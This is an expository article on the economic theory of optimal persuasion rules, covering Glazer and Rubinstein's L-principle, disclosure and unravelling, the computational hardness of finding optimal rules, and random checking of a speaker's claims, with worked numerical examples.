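# Optimal persuasion rules and what a listener should accept from an interested speaker

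## Speakers, listeners and justified requests

The theory of persuasion rules is part of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide. It concerns a listener who must accept or refuse a request, and a speaker who knows whether the listener ought to accept but wants him to accept either way. Employers face such speakers in job interviews, judges when a lawyer argues for a client's release, and managers when a consultant stands to gain if a project goes ahead. The listener can decide in advance which statements will persuade him, and the aim is to find the choice that leads him to the wrong decision least often. Most of the theory's vocabulary comes from two papers by the economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein, *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004) and *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (2006).

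### One applicant, one reference

In one example from the 2004 paper, a worker applies for a job after holding two similar ones. The prospective employer cares about both past jobs but has time to question only one former employer thoroughly. The simplest way to interview the applicant is to ask for one reference and decide whether it is good enough.

Suppose an applicant has had two jobs, each of which went either well or badly, with all four combinations equally likely. The employer wants to hire only someone who did well in both. The applicant can produce a good reference from any job that went well, but may show only one. The *state* is the set of facts that decide whether the request is justified, here the two outcomes, which the speaker (the applicant) knows and the listener (the employer) does not. A *justified request* is one the listener would accept if he knew the state, so here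 the request is justified in only one state of the four, the one in which both jobs went well. A good reference from the first job is a *statement*, which the applicant can make only in the two states in which that job went well.

A *persuasion rule* gives, for each possible statement, the probability that the listener accepts. If the employer accepts any good reference, he hires everybody with at least one success. He is then wrong in two of the four states, so his *error probability* is 1/2. If he insists on a good reference from the first job, he is wrong only about the applicant who did well there and badly afterwards, and his error probability falls to 1/4. It is also 1/4 if he refuses everybody, because he wrongly rejects only the applicant who did well twice. A rule may also leave acceptance to chance. If the employer tosses a coin over every good reference, he is wrong half the time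 in three of the four states, so his error probability is 3/8.

Insisting on a reference from the first job works better than accepting one from either job, because it leaves an applicant with a single success fewer ways to be accepted. The choice of the first job looks arbitrary, since a reference from the second proves just as much about the applicant.

Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) define the general problem with four objects. X is the set of states. A is the subset of X in which the listener should accept, and R is the rest of X. The prior p gives the probability p(x) that the listener assigns to each state x before he hears anything. The function σ gives the set σ(x) of statements the speaker can make in each state x, and he makes exactly one of them. Making statement s proves that the true state is one in which s is available.

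Limits on evidence enter through σ. If the speaker may show two facts together, the pair counts as an additional statement, but if he has time to show only one, the pair is not in the set of available statements. A speaker can prove that he has a piece of evidence but may be unable to prove that he lacks one. For example, an employer cannot distinguish an applicant who has no good reference because his first job went badly from one who has a good reference but doesn't show it.

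A persuasion rule f assigns each statement s a number f(s) between 0 and 1, the chance that the listener accepts after hearing it. The speaker knows the rule and picks the available statement with the highest f(s). Write α(x) for the chance of acceptance that he secures in this way in state x. The error probability in that state, μ(x), is 1 − α(x) if x belongs to A and α(x) if x belongs to R. Over all states the listener's error probability is

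m(f) = Σ p(x) μ(x),

and an optimal rule makes this sum as small as possible. Glazer and Rubinstein find such rules by looking for small groups of states in which some error is unavoidable whatever the listener does.

### Friends and advocates

People usually interpret each other's remarks without trouble, so why does a listener need special rules? The standard account of how people do this comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. His *Logic and Conversation* (1975) starts from the fact that speakers regularly convey more than their words mean. For example, someone asked how a friend is getting on at a bank replies that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The hearer works out what the reply implies by supposing that the speaker is trying to contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires, which Grice called the cooperative principle. Its more specific maxims are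 to give as much information as the exchange needs, to say nothing you believe false or lack evidence for, to be relevant, and to be clear.

In an example from Glazer and Rubinstein's 2006 paper, ten people will vote in an election between two candidates, and the speaker knows which candidate each of them prefers. He tells you that three of them, *a*, *d* and *g*, support candidate A. If he is a friend in casual conversation, this is good evidence that A will win, because you assume that he chose three people who represent the majority. If he wants to convince you that A will win, whether or not it is true, this is weak evidence, because you suspect that he went looking for three supporters.

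If each of the ten voters is equally likely to favour either candidate, independently of the others, the chance that A has at least six votes is 38 per cent before anybody speaks. A friend and an advocate may then each prove that *a*, *d* and *g* favour A. If the friend asked three voters at random and reports that all three favour A, the chance rises to 77 per cent. If the advocate names three of A's supporters, picked at random, whenever there are at least three, it rises only to 40 per cent, because he could have made a statement of that kind in about 95 per cent of all cases.

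Grice was uneasy about how far his principle reached. For a time he thought of it as something like a contract between people with a common aim, such as two people mending a car, but quarrels and letter writing did not fit. He hoped to show instead that anybody who cares about informing or influencing others has reason to keep to the maxims, though he admitted that he was uncertain whether he could. Glazer and Rubinstein replace the common aim with a fictitious designer, who fixes the rules of interpretation before the talk begins, knowing that the speaker will exploit them. The designer wants the listener to decide correctly as often as possible.

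The designer is a benchmark and does not explain how real listeners acquire their habits of judging arguments. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein treat the interpretation of arguments as something already in the listener's mind, which he does not choose. On that view, the theory can show that a habit would serve a listener well, but other evidence would be needed to show that people have the habit for that reason.

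### What the speaker can send, and who commits

The advocate in the voting example selects his supporters but does not invent them. This matters because a message that the speaker can send in any state is *cheap talk* and proves nothing by itself. Any applicant, for example, can announce that both his jobs went well. *Hard evidence* is a statement that the speaker can make only in certain states, so it proves that one of those states holds. A speaker can also *design* evidence, as when a prosecutor decides what an investigation will test before he knows whether the defendant is guilty, and must then report what it finds. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion.

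The models also differ in who can make a *commitment*, which means fixing one's conduct in advance with no chance to revise it. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) presents a single framework that varies whether messages are verifiable and how far the speaker can commit. Cheap talk, the disclosure of hard evidence and Bayesian persuasion are special cases of it. The comparison below also includes Glazer and Rubinstein's two models, in which the listener commits.

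| Model | What the speaker can send | Who commits |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Any message in any state | Nobody |
| Disclosure | Hard evidence, which he may show or withhold | Nobody |
| Persuasion rules (2006) | Hard evidence, usually in limited amounts | The listener, to what he will accept |
| One check (2004) | Cheap talk, of which the listener can check one part | The listener, to what he will check and accept |
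| Bayesian persuasion | The result of a test that he designed | The speaker, to the test and to an honest report |

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) distinguishes commitment by the listener from commitment by the speaker. A line of research that began with Glazer and Rubinstein's 2004 paper looks for conditions under which the listener gains nothing by binding himself, whereas Bayesian persuasion studies what a speaker gains by binding himself before he knows the state. Glazer and Rubinstein conclude that, when the number of states is finite, the listener would still want to follow an optimal rule after hearing the statement.

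### When the speaker can prove everything

Suppose a speaker can present unlimited hard evidence for free. For example, a seller has an item of quality 1, 2, 3 or 4. The buyer thinks each is equally likely and pays whatever he expects the quality to be. The seller can prove the quality or keep quiet, but he cannot lie.

If every seller kept quiet, the buyer would pay the average, 2.5. A seller with quality 3 or 4 would earn more by proving it, because the buyer would then pay 3 or 4. Only sellers with quality 1 or 2 would still keep quiet, so the buyer would pay a quiet seller 1.5. A seller with quality 2 would then also do better to prove it. That leaves only quality 1, so the buyer would pay a quiet seller 1. The buyer therefore learns the quality in every case, although no law requires the seller to reveal it and sellers with quality 1 or 2 would earn more if all sellers kept quiet. Economists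 call this result *unravelling*.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, proved that a seller who can prove his product's quality will reveal it exactly, even if he has no competitors and will never meet the buyer again. If two different qualities led to the same disclosure, the buyer would pay a price between what the two are worth to him, and the seller of the better one could earn more by proving exactly what he had. So no two qualities can share a disclosure. Vague statements do not help the seller either. Suppose a box may hold up to 100 apples. A seller who truthfully says that it holds at least six must have exactly six, since with seven he would have said seven.

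Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman with several pieces of data, any of which he may report or conceal. In equilibrium the buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, a stance Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to report everything that matters to the purchase. Milgrom also ruled out a buyer who resolves to ignore the salesman. Silence would then do the salesman no harm, but the buyer would be acting against his own interest whenever he heard a precise report.

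A listener who only accepts or refuses can avoid every mistake if speakers can fully prove their claims. For example, an employer who wants applicants of level 3 or 4 can refuse everyone who does not prove that he is at least level 3. An applicant at level 4 may prove only that much, but the employer doesn't need to know more.

The argument depends on several assumptions holding at once. Grossman assumed that disclosures take almost no effort to communicate and verify. That is plausible for the weight of a diamond, but not for a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers, which a patient might need years of medical school to appreciate. Milgrom assumed that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, so the buyer can verify even the claim "I have reported everything I know". But an employer who does not know how many jobs an applicant has held learns little from a missing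 second reference, because the applicant may have held only one job.

Milgrom also worked out a case in which the buyer can take in only k of the salesman's N facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one he heard. That inference is sensible, but the buyer can no longer work out what the other facts are.

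Persuasion rules are useful because of limits like these. The employer who can see only one reference errs with probability at least 1/4, but if the applicant could hand over both, the employer could demand both and never err. Glazer and Rubinstein make the same point about a decision that depends on which side has the majority of five facts. With no constraint, the listener could ask one party to show three facts in his favour and rule for him if he did. In practice, each argument takes time and the listener's attention, since a party to a court case has to bring witnesses and a scientist has to explain why a finding supports a hypothesis.

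### Which errors count

The quantity m(f) reflects two judgements about what a good rule should do. One is that all errors are equally bad. In their paper on debate, Glazer and Rubinstein concede that this is counterintuitive, since refusing a request that all five facts support feels like a bigger mistake than refusing one that three of the five support. Their results still hold if each error in state x is given a weight c(x) and the rule is chosen to minimise Σ p(x) c(x) μ(x). Only the product of a state's probability and its weight then matters, so doubling the weight of an error in a state has the same effect on the choice of rule as doubling that state's probability.

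The best rule can also depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. For the employer above, insisting on a reference from the first job and refusing everybody both had an error probability of 1/4. If hiring the wrong person is three times as bad as turning away the right one, refusing everybody is clearly better. If turning away the right person is three times as bad, he should ask for the reference.

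The other judgement is that the speaker's interests do not count, and changing the weights on the listener's errors does not bring them in. Glazer and Rubinstein's 2004 paper contains a case with 25 equally likely states, in nine of which the request is justified. Under one rule, the listener asks to see a particular strong fact, and he wrongly accepts in four states and wrongly refuses in four. Under another, he lets the speaker describe the state, checks half of the description at random and accepts if that half is true. He then never refuses a justified request, but he accepts each of the 16 unjustified ones with probability 1/2, so he again makes eight errors on average. The listener therefore has no reason to prefer either rule. The speaker gets his way with probability 9/25 under the first and 17/25 under the second, so giving his interests any weight would favour the random check.

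## Which statements to accept when the speaker can show only a few facts

The employer who sees only one reference cannot avoid error, because any reference that an applicant he should hire can show could also come from an applicant with only one success. Glazer and Rubinstein used this observation to develop a method for finding optimal rules and proving them optimal.

### The L-principle

An *L* consists of a state x in which the request is justified and a set T of states in which it is not, such that every statement the speaker can make in x is also available in at least one state in T. For example, the applicant who did well in both jobs forms an L with the two who did well in only one. On a chart with one job on each axis, the applicant who did well in both is at the corner of the letter and the other two are at its ends.

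The L-principle, which Glazer and Rubinstein introduced in their 2004 paper, is that the listener's error probabilities in the states of an L add up to at least 1, whatever rule he uses. To prove it, take any persuasion rule f and suppose that s is the speaker's best statement in state x. The listener accepts it with probability f(s). He ought to accept, so his error probability in x is 1 − f(s). By the definition of an L, the speaker could also make statement s in some unjustified state t. He may have something better to say in t, but he can always fall back on s, so the listener accepts in t with probability f(s) or more, and every such acceptance is an error. The errors in x and t therefore come to at least (1 − f(s)) + f(s) = 1. The other states in T can only add to this, so

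μ(x) + Σ μ(t) ≥ 1,

where the sum runs over the states t in T.

Each of the three states in the employer's L has probability 1/4, which proves that no rule can bring his error probability below 1/4.

When there are many states, a single L gives only a weak lower bound on the listener's errors. But if there are several L's and no two share a state, each forces a separate error. With equally likely states and H such L's, the listener makes at least H errors, counting a state in which he errs half the time as half an error. A rule that makes exactly H errors is therefore optimal.

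### Two tasks and one score

Suppose a speaker has performed two tasks and wants to persuade the listener that he did better than average overall. His score in each task is the proportion of the population he beat, so it lies between 0 and 1. The two scores are independent, and every value is equally likely. His claim is justified if the scores add up to at least 1, but he has time to prove only one score.

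The listener might accept anyone who proves a score above 1/2, since that shows the speaker is above average at something. The listener then never refuses a justified request, because two scores that add up to at least 1 cannot both be below 1/2. But he also accepts half of the unjustified ones, such as a request from a speaker with scores of 0.6 and 0.1. His error probability is 1/4, the same as if he ignored the speaker and always checked the first score.

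Suppose instead that he requires a score of at least z, where z is 1/2 or more. He wrongly accepts a speaker who has a score of at least z but whose scores add up to less than 1, which happens with probability (1 − z)². He wrongly refuses a speaker whose scores are both below z but add up to at least 1, which happens with probability (2z − 1)²/2. The total probability of error is smallest at z = 2/3, where it equals 1/9 + 1/18 = 1/6. The listener now wrongly refuses a speaker with two scores of 0.6 and wrongly accepts one with 0.7 and 0.1, but he is wrong a third less often than before.

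This calculation compares thresholds only with each other. The listener can use L's to show that no other rule does better. The argument is easiest to follow when each score is a whole number from 1 to 5 and the request is justified if the two scores add up to at least 7. In the table below, J marks a justified state, and cells with the same number belong to the same L.

| Second score | First score 1 | First score 2 | First score 3 | First score 4 | First score 5 |
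|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | J1 | J | J | J |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | J2 | J5 | J |
| 3 | 3 | – | – | J3 | J |
| 2 | 4 | – | – | 5 | J4 |
| 1 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In the L numbered 2, the justified state has a first score of 3 and a second score of 4. The speaker could also prove the 3 if his second score were only 1, or the 4 if his first score were only 1, so any rule makes at least one error among these three states. The table contains five such L's with no cell in common, so every rule makes at least five errors in the 25 states. A listener who demands to see a 5 makes exactly five, one in each L. He wrongly refuses the speakers with scores of 3 and 4, 4 and 3, and 4 and 4, and wrongly accepts those with 1 and 5 and with 5 and 1.

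When the scores can take any value between 0 and 1, Glazer and Rubinstein replace the cells with triangles. The justified states in which neither score exceeds 2/3 form a triangle with an area of 1/18. If either score in such a state falls by 1/3, the total drops to 1 or less and the request is no longer justified, apart from a borderline case with probability zero. The original state and the two lowered ones form an L. Shifting the triangle by 1/3 along each axis in turn gives two copies of it among the unjustified states, so the listener's errors over the three triangles must have a total probability of at least 1/18.

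The same argument works for two more triangles of justified states. One contains the states with a first score between 1/3 and 2/3, a second score above 2/3 and a total below 4/3, and either score can fall by 1/3. The other is its mirror image. There the second score falls by 1/3 but the first has to fall by 2/3, since a drop of 1/3 would land on unjustified states that already belong to another L. None of the nine triangles overlap, so the error probability of any rule is at least 3/18 = 1/6. The threshold of 2/3 reaches this bound, so it is optimal among all rules.

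### Five facts and an arbitrary grouping

In the next example, the request is justified if at least three of five facts favour the speaker. Each fact does so with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so there are 32 equally likely states, and the request is justified in 16 of them. The speaker may show only two of the five facts.

A listener who accepts any two favourable facts never refuses a justified request, but he wrongly accepts in all ten states where exactly two facts favour the speaker. If the facts are numbered 1 to 5 and he accepts only two neighbouring ones (1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, or 4 and 5), he wrongly accepts in only four states. He also wrongly refuses in the state where only facts 1, 3 and 5 favour the speaker, because no two of them are neighbours, so he makes five errors in total.

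Glazer and Rubinstein found a rule that makes only four errors. The listener divides the facts into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and accepts the request if the speaker shows two favourable facts from the same group. Any three facts include two from the same group, so he accepts every justified request. He errs only when exactly two facts are favourable and both are in the same group, which happens in four states: 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5.

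In one illustration, the facts are the opinions of Alice, Beth, Christina, Dan and Edward. The listener should find the opinions of two people of the same sex more persuasive than those of a man and a woman, even though sex has nothing to do with the question. The opinions of Alice and Dan are as much evidence about the majority as those of Alice and Beth.

An irrelevant grouping helps because it takes away some of the speaker's freedom to select. Each pair of facts that the listener agrees to accept causes one error, in the state where those two facts are the only favourable ones. It also lets through three speakers with exactly three favourable facts, since any of the remaining facts could be the third. The listener must let through all ten such speakers and wants to do it with as few pairs as possible. Three pairs let through at most nine. Four pairs let through twelve, counting repeats,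 so at most two can be repeats. The neighbouring pairs produce three repeats. For example, the pair 1 and 2 and the pair 2 and 3 both let through the speaker with facts 1, 2 and 3. The grouping produces only two repeats, both of the speaker with facts 1, 2 and 3.

Any division into three and two works equally well, which gives ten optimal rules, one for each choice of the smaller group. Sher (2014), in *Persuasion and dynamic communication*, pointed out that no optimal rule in this example treats all five facts alike. A listener who insists on treating them alike can do no better than accept any two, and he makes ten errors instead of four. But the listener and the speaker must both know the grouping beforehand, and a division by sex is useful only because people notice it without being told.

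L's show that no rule without lotteries makes fewer than four errors. Consider the state in which facts 1, 2 and 3 favour the speaker. Together with the three states in which only two of these facts favour him, it forms an L. There is a similar L for each of the ten states with exactly three favourable facts, so there are ten inequalities. Each state with two favourable facts appears in three of them, because any of the other facts could be the third. Let J be the number of errors in states with three favourable facts and U the number in states with two. Adding up the inequalities gives

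J + 3U ≥ 10.

Without lotteries, the listener is either right or wrong in each state, so J and U are whole numbers. If U is 3, J must be at least 1, and if U is 2, J must be at least 4. The total is therefore at least 4.

### Why acceptance never needs a lottery

The five-facts argument does not yet cover rules that decide acceptance by lottery. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that, when the number of states is finite, some optimal rule uses no lottery. They showed how to remove the lotteries from any rule without making it worse.

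Suppose a rule has some acceptance probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Let q be the smallest of them and q′ the next smallest, or 1 if there is no other. Among the states in which the speaker's best chance of acceptance is exactly q, let a be the total probability of the justified states and r that of the unjustified ones.

The listener can either raise q to q′ or lower it to 0. Raising it lets speakers in the group succeed more often and affects nobody else, because every other speaker either already has a chance of at least q′ or cannot make any of the statements concerned. The error probability then changes by (q′ − q)(r − a). If the listener lowers q to 0, speakers in the group always fail, since all their other statements already had a chance of 0, and the error probability changes by q(a − r). So if a is at least as large as r, raising q does not increase the error, and otherwise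 lowering q reduces it. Either change leaves the rule with one fewer fractional probability, and the listener can repeat the step until none is left.

The employer who tossed a coin over every good reference had an error probability of 3/8. His only fractional acceptance probability is 1/2, and it applies to the applicant who did well twice, with a = 1/4, and the two applicants with a single success, with r = 1/2. Since r exceeds a, he should lower this probability to 0, which means refusing everybody. His error probability then drops by (1/2)(1/2 − 1/4) = 1/8, to 1/4.

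The process must end, so the rule can have only finitely many acceptance probabilities. This is no real restriction when there are finitely many states, because the listener can refuse every statement that the speaker would not choose in any state, and every speaker's chance of acceptance stays the same. If there are infinitely many states, a rule without lotteries may not achieve the lowest possible error probability, but it can come as close as the listener likes.

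The result applies only to randomness in the listener's final decision. A listener who can choose which of the speaker's claims to check may do better by choosing at random.

### The best rule as an optimisation problem

Since the listener can do without lotteries, the search for an optimal rule becomes a choice of the states in which to be wrong. Give each state x a number μ(x), which is 1 if the listener errs there and 0 if he does not. Glazer and Rubinstein showed that he should solve this problem:

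minimise Σ p(x) μ(x), with every μ(x) equal to 0 or 1, and with the μ's in each minimal L adding up to at least 1.

An L is minimal if removing any one of its unjustified states leaves a set that is not an L. The L-principle implies that every persuasion rule satisfies the constraints. Glazer and Rubinstein still have to show that some rule produces the errors in the solution, so they construct one.

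The listener accepts a statement if the speaker could make it in some justified state with μ = 0 and every unjustified state in which he could make it has μ = 1. The listener refuses all other statements. An unjustified state with μ = 0 then causes no error, because the listener refuses everything the speaker could say there. A justified state with μ = 0 causes no error either. If the speaker had no acceptable statement there, he could also make each of his available statements in some unjustified state with μ = 0. Those unjustified states and the justified one would form an L whose μ's add up to 0, which the constraints forbid.

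The employer has just one minimal L, and he can put the error on any of its three states. The three optimal rules are therefore to refuse everybody, to accept a good reference from the first job, or to accept one from the second.

Allowing the μ's to take any value between 0 and 1 turns the task into a linear programme, which computers solve quickly. But the answer may be lower than any persuasion rule can achieve. In the five-facts example, setting μ to 1/3 in each of the ten states with two favourable facts and to 0 everywhere else satisfies all the constraints and gives a total of 10/3 errors. No smaller total is possible, because J + 3U is at least 10 and so J + U is at least 10/3.

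No persuasion rule makes only 10/3 errors. If one did, the listener could remove its lotteries without adding errors and get a rule with fewer than four, which is impossible. If he tries to err only a third of the time in every state with two favourable facts, he must accept each pair with probability 1/3. But speakers with three, four or five favourable facts can also show only two, so he refuses them two-thirds of the time. On average he errs in 16 × 2/3 + 10 × 1/3 = 14 of the 32 states, which is worse than accepting any two facts.

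The listener would need to always accept a speaker with three favourable facts and accept one with only two a third of the time, even though both can show the same pair. He can do this by hearing the speaker's claim and then picking at random which two facts to see. Sher suggests that an arbitrary grouping is an imperfect substitute for such questioning. In this example the grouping leads to 4 errors and the questioning to 10/3, a difference of two-thirds of an error.

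Whole numbers also matter in an example where the speaker wants to show that the median of three values is above 1/2. The values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and he may reveal one of them. Adding up the L constraints gives a lower bound of 1.5 errors over the eight equally likely patterns of high and low values, but without lotteries the number of errors must be whole, so the listener makes at least two. One optimal rule is to accept if the first value is above 1/2. The listener then errs if only the first value is high or only the first is low, with total probability 1/4. Under this rule, a value of 0.9 persuades him no more than 0.6 does, because the request depends on how many values are above 1/2, and 0.9 gives no more information about the other two. In the two-task example the size of the score matters, because a higher score in one task makes up for a lower score in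 the other.

### How hard the best rule is to find

In the five-facts example, the listener could find the best rule by trying all 1,024 sets of pairs. With 20 facts there are 190 pairs and more than 10^57 sets of them, too many to try. The examples so far have simple solutions because their states have a regular structure, which the listener cannot count on in general.

Sher proved that finding the best rule is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. Sher's proof translates a known hard problem, *set cover*, into a persuasion problem. In set cover, one must choose as few sets as possible from a collection while still including every element. Sher makes each element a justified state and each set an unjustified state. Each set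 has its own statement, which the speaker can make in that unjustified state and in the justified state of every element in the set. The justified states are so probable that the listener's best rule accepts the speaker in all of them. Each statement the listener accepts adds one error, so the best rule uses the fewest statements that cover every justified state, and these correspond to the fewest sets that include every element. The listener who chose pairs in the five-facts example was solving a small problem of the same kind.

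Even a nearly optimal rule can be hard to find. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas, 2020) measures a rule by the probability that the listener decides correctly. He can always be right at least half the time by accepting everybody or refusing everybody, whichever is correct more often. No rule can be right more than all the time, so this choice is within a factor of 2 of the optimum. The paper proves that guaranteeing any constant factor below 2 is NP-hard. In the worst cases, some rule is almost always right, but a fast algorithm cannot be relied on to find one that does much better than a coin toss.

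A fast algorithm can get closer to the best rule when the speaker has few statements to choose from. If he has at most d statements in each state, an algorithm by Hoefer and colleagues comes within a factor of 2 − 1/d². For two statements, as when a job applicant can offer a reference from either of two past jobs, that factor is 1.75, but a more elaborate method reduces it to 1.1. If the best rule is right 88 per cent of the time, this method finds one that is right at least 80 per cent of the time. Even with at most two statements, no fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best rule, because Sher's translation can produce problems in which the speaker never has more than two.

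Sher can also solve a class of problems exactly, those that meet a condition he calls *foresight*. In every justified state, one of the available statements must be the hardest to fake, meaning that any unjustified speaker who could make it could also make all the others available in the justified state. The five-facts example fails this test. A speaker with facts 1, 2 and 3 can show any of three pairs, and for each pair there is an unjustified speaker who can show it but neither of the others.

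With foresight, the listener knows which statement to demand from each justified speaker. Every minimal L then consists of two states, a justified one and an unjustified one in which the speaker can say everything they could say in the justified one. Sher works through an example with eight states and six statements, here labelled *a* to *f*.

| State | Request | Probability, in sixteenths | Statements available |
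|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Justified | 3 | *a, b, c* |
| 2 | Justified | 2 | *b, c* |
| 3 | Unjustified | 1 | *c* |
| 4 | Justified | 1 | *a, c, d, e* |
| 5 | Justified | 2 | *c, e* |
| 6 | Unjustified | 3 | *b, c, f* |
| 7 | Unjustified | 1 | *a, b, c, f* |
| 8 | Unjustified | 3 | *a, b, c, e* |

The listener can pair probability from justified states with probability from the unjustified states that imitate them. He pairs 2/16 of state 2 with state 6, 1/16 of state 1 with state 7, another 1/16 of state 1 with state 8, and 2/16 of state 5 with state 8. This uses no more of any state than its probability, and each pair is an L, so his error probability must be at least the total he has paired, 6/16. If he accepts only *a*, *d* and *e*, he wrongly refuses in state 2 and wrongly accepts in states 7 and 8, and his error probability is exactly 6/16.

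Pairing off as much probability as possible is a *maximum flow* problem, which means finding the most water that a network of pipes can carry from a source to a drain. In this network, a pipe runs from the source to each justified state and another from each unjustified state to the drain, each with a capacity equal to the probability of its state. Pipes of unlimited capacity connect justified states to the unjustified states that can imitate them. To stop the water, the listener must, for each connected pair, cut either the pipe into the justified state, which means refusing there, or the pipe out of its imitator, which means accepting there. The set of cuts with the smallest total capacity gives the best rule, and that total equals the maximum flow. Fast algorithms for this problem have existed for decades.

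A related problem has a similar boundary between easy and hard cases. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, study how to sort applicants, for example for loans, when each can pass for only certain others. They also find a fast algorithm based on cutting networks, and it works for more than two outcomes. It gives the best rule if, whenever one applicant can pass for a second and the second can pass for a third, the first can also pass for the third. Without this condition, finding the best rule is NP-hard even when the only outcomes are acceptance and refusal.

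The fast algorithm searches only among rules under which everybody reports truthfully, so it can miss the best rule. Suppose there are three levels of applicant, applicants can look one level better than they are, and the listener wants to accept the top two levels. If he accepts everyone who appears to be at least at the middle level, applicants from the bottom get in. If he accepts only those who appear to be at the top, he gets exactly the people he wants, but the middle applicants have to exaggerate. No truthful rule can achieve this.

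In all these problems the listener commits to a rule, so the speaker has the easy task of finding an acceptable statement among those available. The speaker's task is harder when the listener has not announced a rule and simply updates his beliefs on the facts he hears. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) proves that, in this case, choosing which facts to report to raise the listener's belief in a claim as far as possible is NP-complete, like set cover.

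Hoefer and colleagues also consider a speaker who commits in advance to the evidence he will show in each state, while the listener accepts whenever the evidence makes the request more likely to be justified than not. With n states, it is NP-hard to guarantee the speaker a result within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the best, for any ε above 0, even with foresight. The listener could always fall back on accepting or refusing everybody, but a speaker who combines the wrong states under one statement may persuade nobody. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing which statements the listener should end up accepting. Once the speaker has chosen them, a linear programme gives him the rest of the plan.

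This extreme result requires that no statement be available in every state. If the speaker can always keep silent, Hoefer and colleagues give a fast, exact method for finding his best plan. The option of silence does not help a listener who commits. If he accepts silence, he accepts everybody, and if he refuses it, he faces the same problem with the remaining statements.

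## What the listener gains by checking one claim

A speaker who can show only one fact will show the one that helps him most. In Glazer and Rubinstein's 2004 model, the listener picks the fact instead, after hearing the speaker's report. The state has two *aspects*, such as an applicant's performance in each of two past jobs. The speaker knows both and can say anything about them, so his report is cheap talk. The listener can then learn the true value of one aspect before he accepts or refuses. He commits in advance to a rule that sets, for each report, which aspect he will check and which values he will accept. The rule may choose the aspect at random.

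If the listener could not check anything, the speaker's report would be useless to him. *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) explains that the speaker wants a yes in every state, so if one report had a better chance of acceptance than the others, every speaker would make it. When a check follows, the report becomes useful because it can direct the listener to one aspect or the other, and because the check may refute its claims.

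### Two witnesses

In one of the 2004 examples, the police hold a suspect on the testimony of two witnesses. His lawyer asks the judge to release him, saying that the testimonies contradict each other. The judge should release him if they do, but has time to question only one witness. Suppose each witness names one of I possible times, and all I² combinations are equally likely. The request is justified whenever the two times differ.

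The judge learns nothing about whether the two witnesses agree by hearing only one. He can do much better if he first asks the lawyer what each witness will say, then tosses a fair coin to decide which one to question. He releases the suspect if the lawyer has named two different times and the witness confirms the lawyer's account. If the times differ, the lawyer tells the truth and always succeeds. If both witnesses say nine o'clock, the lawyer has to misreport one of them, and the judge catches him half the time. The judge therefore errs half the time in each of the I states where the witnesses agree and never in the others, for a total of I/2 expected errors.

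Without a coin, the judge could ask the lawyer for a witness who names any time other than nine o'clock. A lawyer with a justified request can always provide one, because two witnesses who disagree cannot both say nine. But a lawyer whose witnesses both say ten, or both say eleven, can also provide one, so with I possible times the judge makes I − 1 errors. With three possible times, the coin reduces the expected number of errors from 2 to 1.5 among nine states. With ten, the number falls from 9 to 5 among a hundred states.

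Neither figure can be improved, and the proof uses sets of three states called L's. In this model, an L consists of a justified state and two unjustified ones, one that shares its first aspect and one that shares its second. Suppose the speaker in the justified state makes his best report. Whatever the coin shows, the listener either refuses, which is an error, or accepts after checking at most one aspect. If he accepts, an unjustified speaker who shares that aspect could have made the same report and been accepted. The three error probabilities therefore add up to at least 1, as they do when the speaker chooses what to show.

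Take any two times. The state in which the first witness names one and the second names the other forms an L with the two states in which both witnesses name the same one of these times. There are I(I − 1)/2 pairs of times, and each state where the witnesses agree belongs to the L's of I − 1 pairs. If J is the number of errors where the witnesses disagree and U the number where they agree, adding up the inequalities gives

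J + (I − 1)U ≥ I(I − 1)/2,

so J + U is at least I/2.

A judge who uses no coin is either right or wrong in each state. Suppose he is right in k of the I states where the witnesses agree. Then for any two of those k times, he must be wrong in both states where one witness names one time and the other witness names the other. He therefore makes at least (I − k) + k(k − 1) errors. This is smallest at k = 1, so he makes at least I − 1 errors.

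### Why the threat reveals more than the check

The judge hears only one witness, chosen by a coin toss, but the lawyer must first make a claim about each. Only a lawyer who can truthfully name two different times is sure to pass the check. Ball and Gao point out that a random check leads the speaker to convey more information than the listener verifies.

*Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) gives an extreme example. One person holds document 1, another holds document 2, and a third holds both. A payer wants to give a dollar to the third person and nothing to the others, but can look at only one document. He asks anyone who claims to have both for one of the two, chosen at random. He pays a dollar if the person produces it and imposes a fine of ten dollars if not. A person with a single document who claimed to have both would lose $4.50 on average, so he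 doesn't make the claim. The person with both documents can make it without risk, and by doing so he in effect shows that he has both.

Glazer and Rubinstein's listener cannot impose fines. A speaker caught lying is only refused, as he would have been had he told the truth, so speakers with unjustified requests keep trying and some succeed. Checking a claim at random may therefore gain the listener nothing. Suppose an employer wants to hire only applicants who did well in both past jobs. If he checks one claim at random, he hires each applicant with a single success half the time, and his error probability is 1/4. Insisting on a reference from the first job gives the same error probability.

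Tossing a coin helps the judge because his L's overlap, and the errors in each L must add up to at least one. With three possible times, there are three states in which the witnesses agree, and any two of them belong to a common L. If the judge errs with probability one half in each of these states, he satisfies every L with a total of 1.5 errors. Without the coin, he must err in two of the three states. The employer has only one L, so a coin can't reduce his total below one error.

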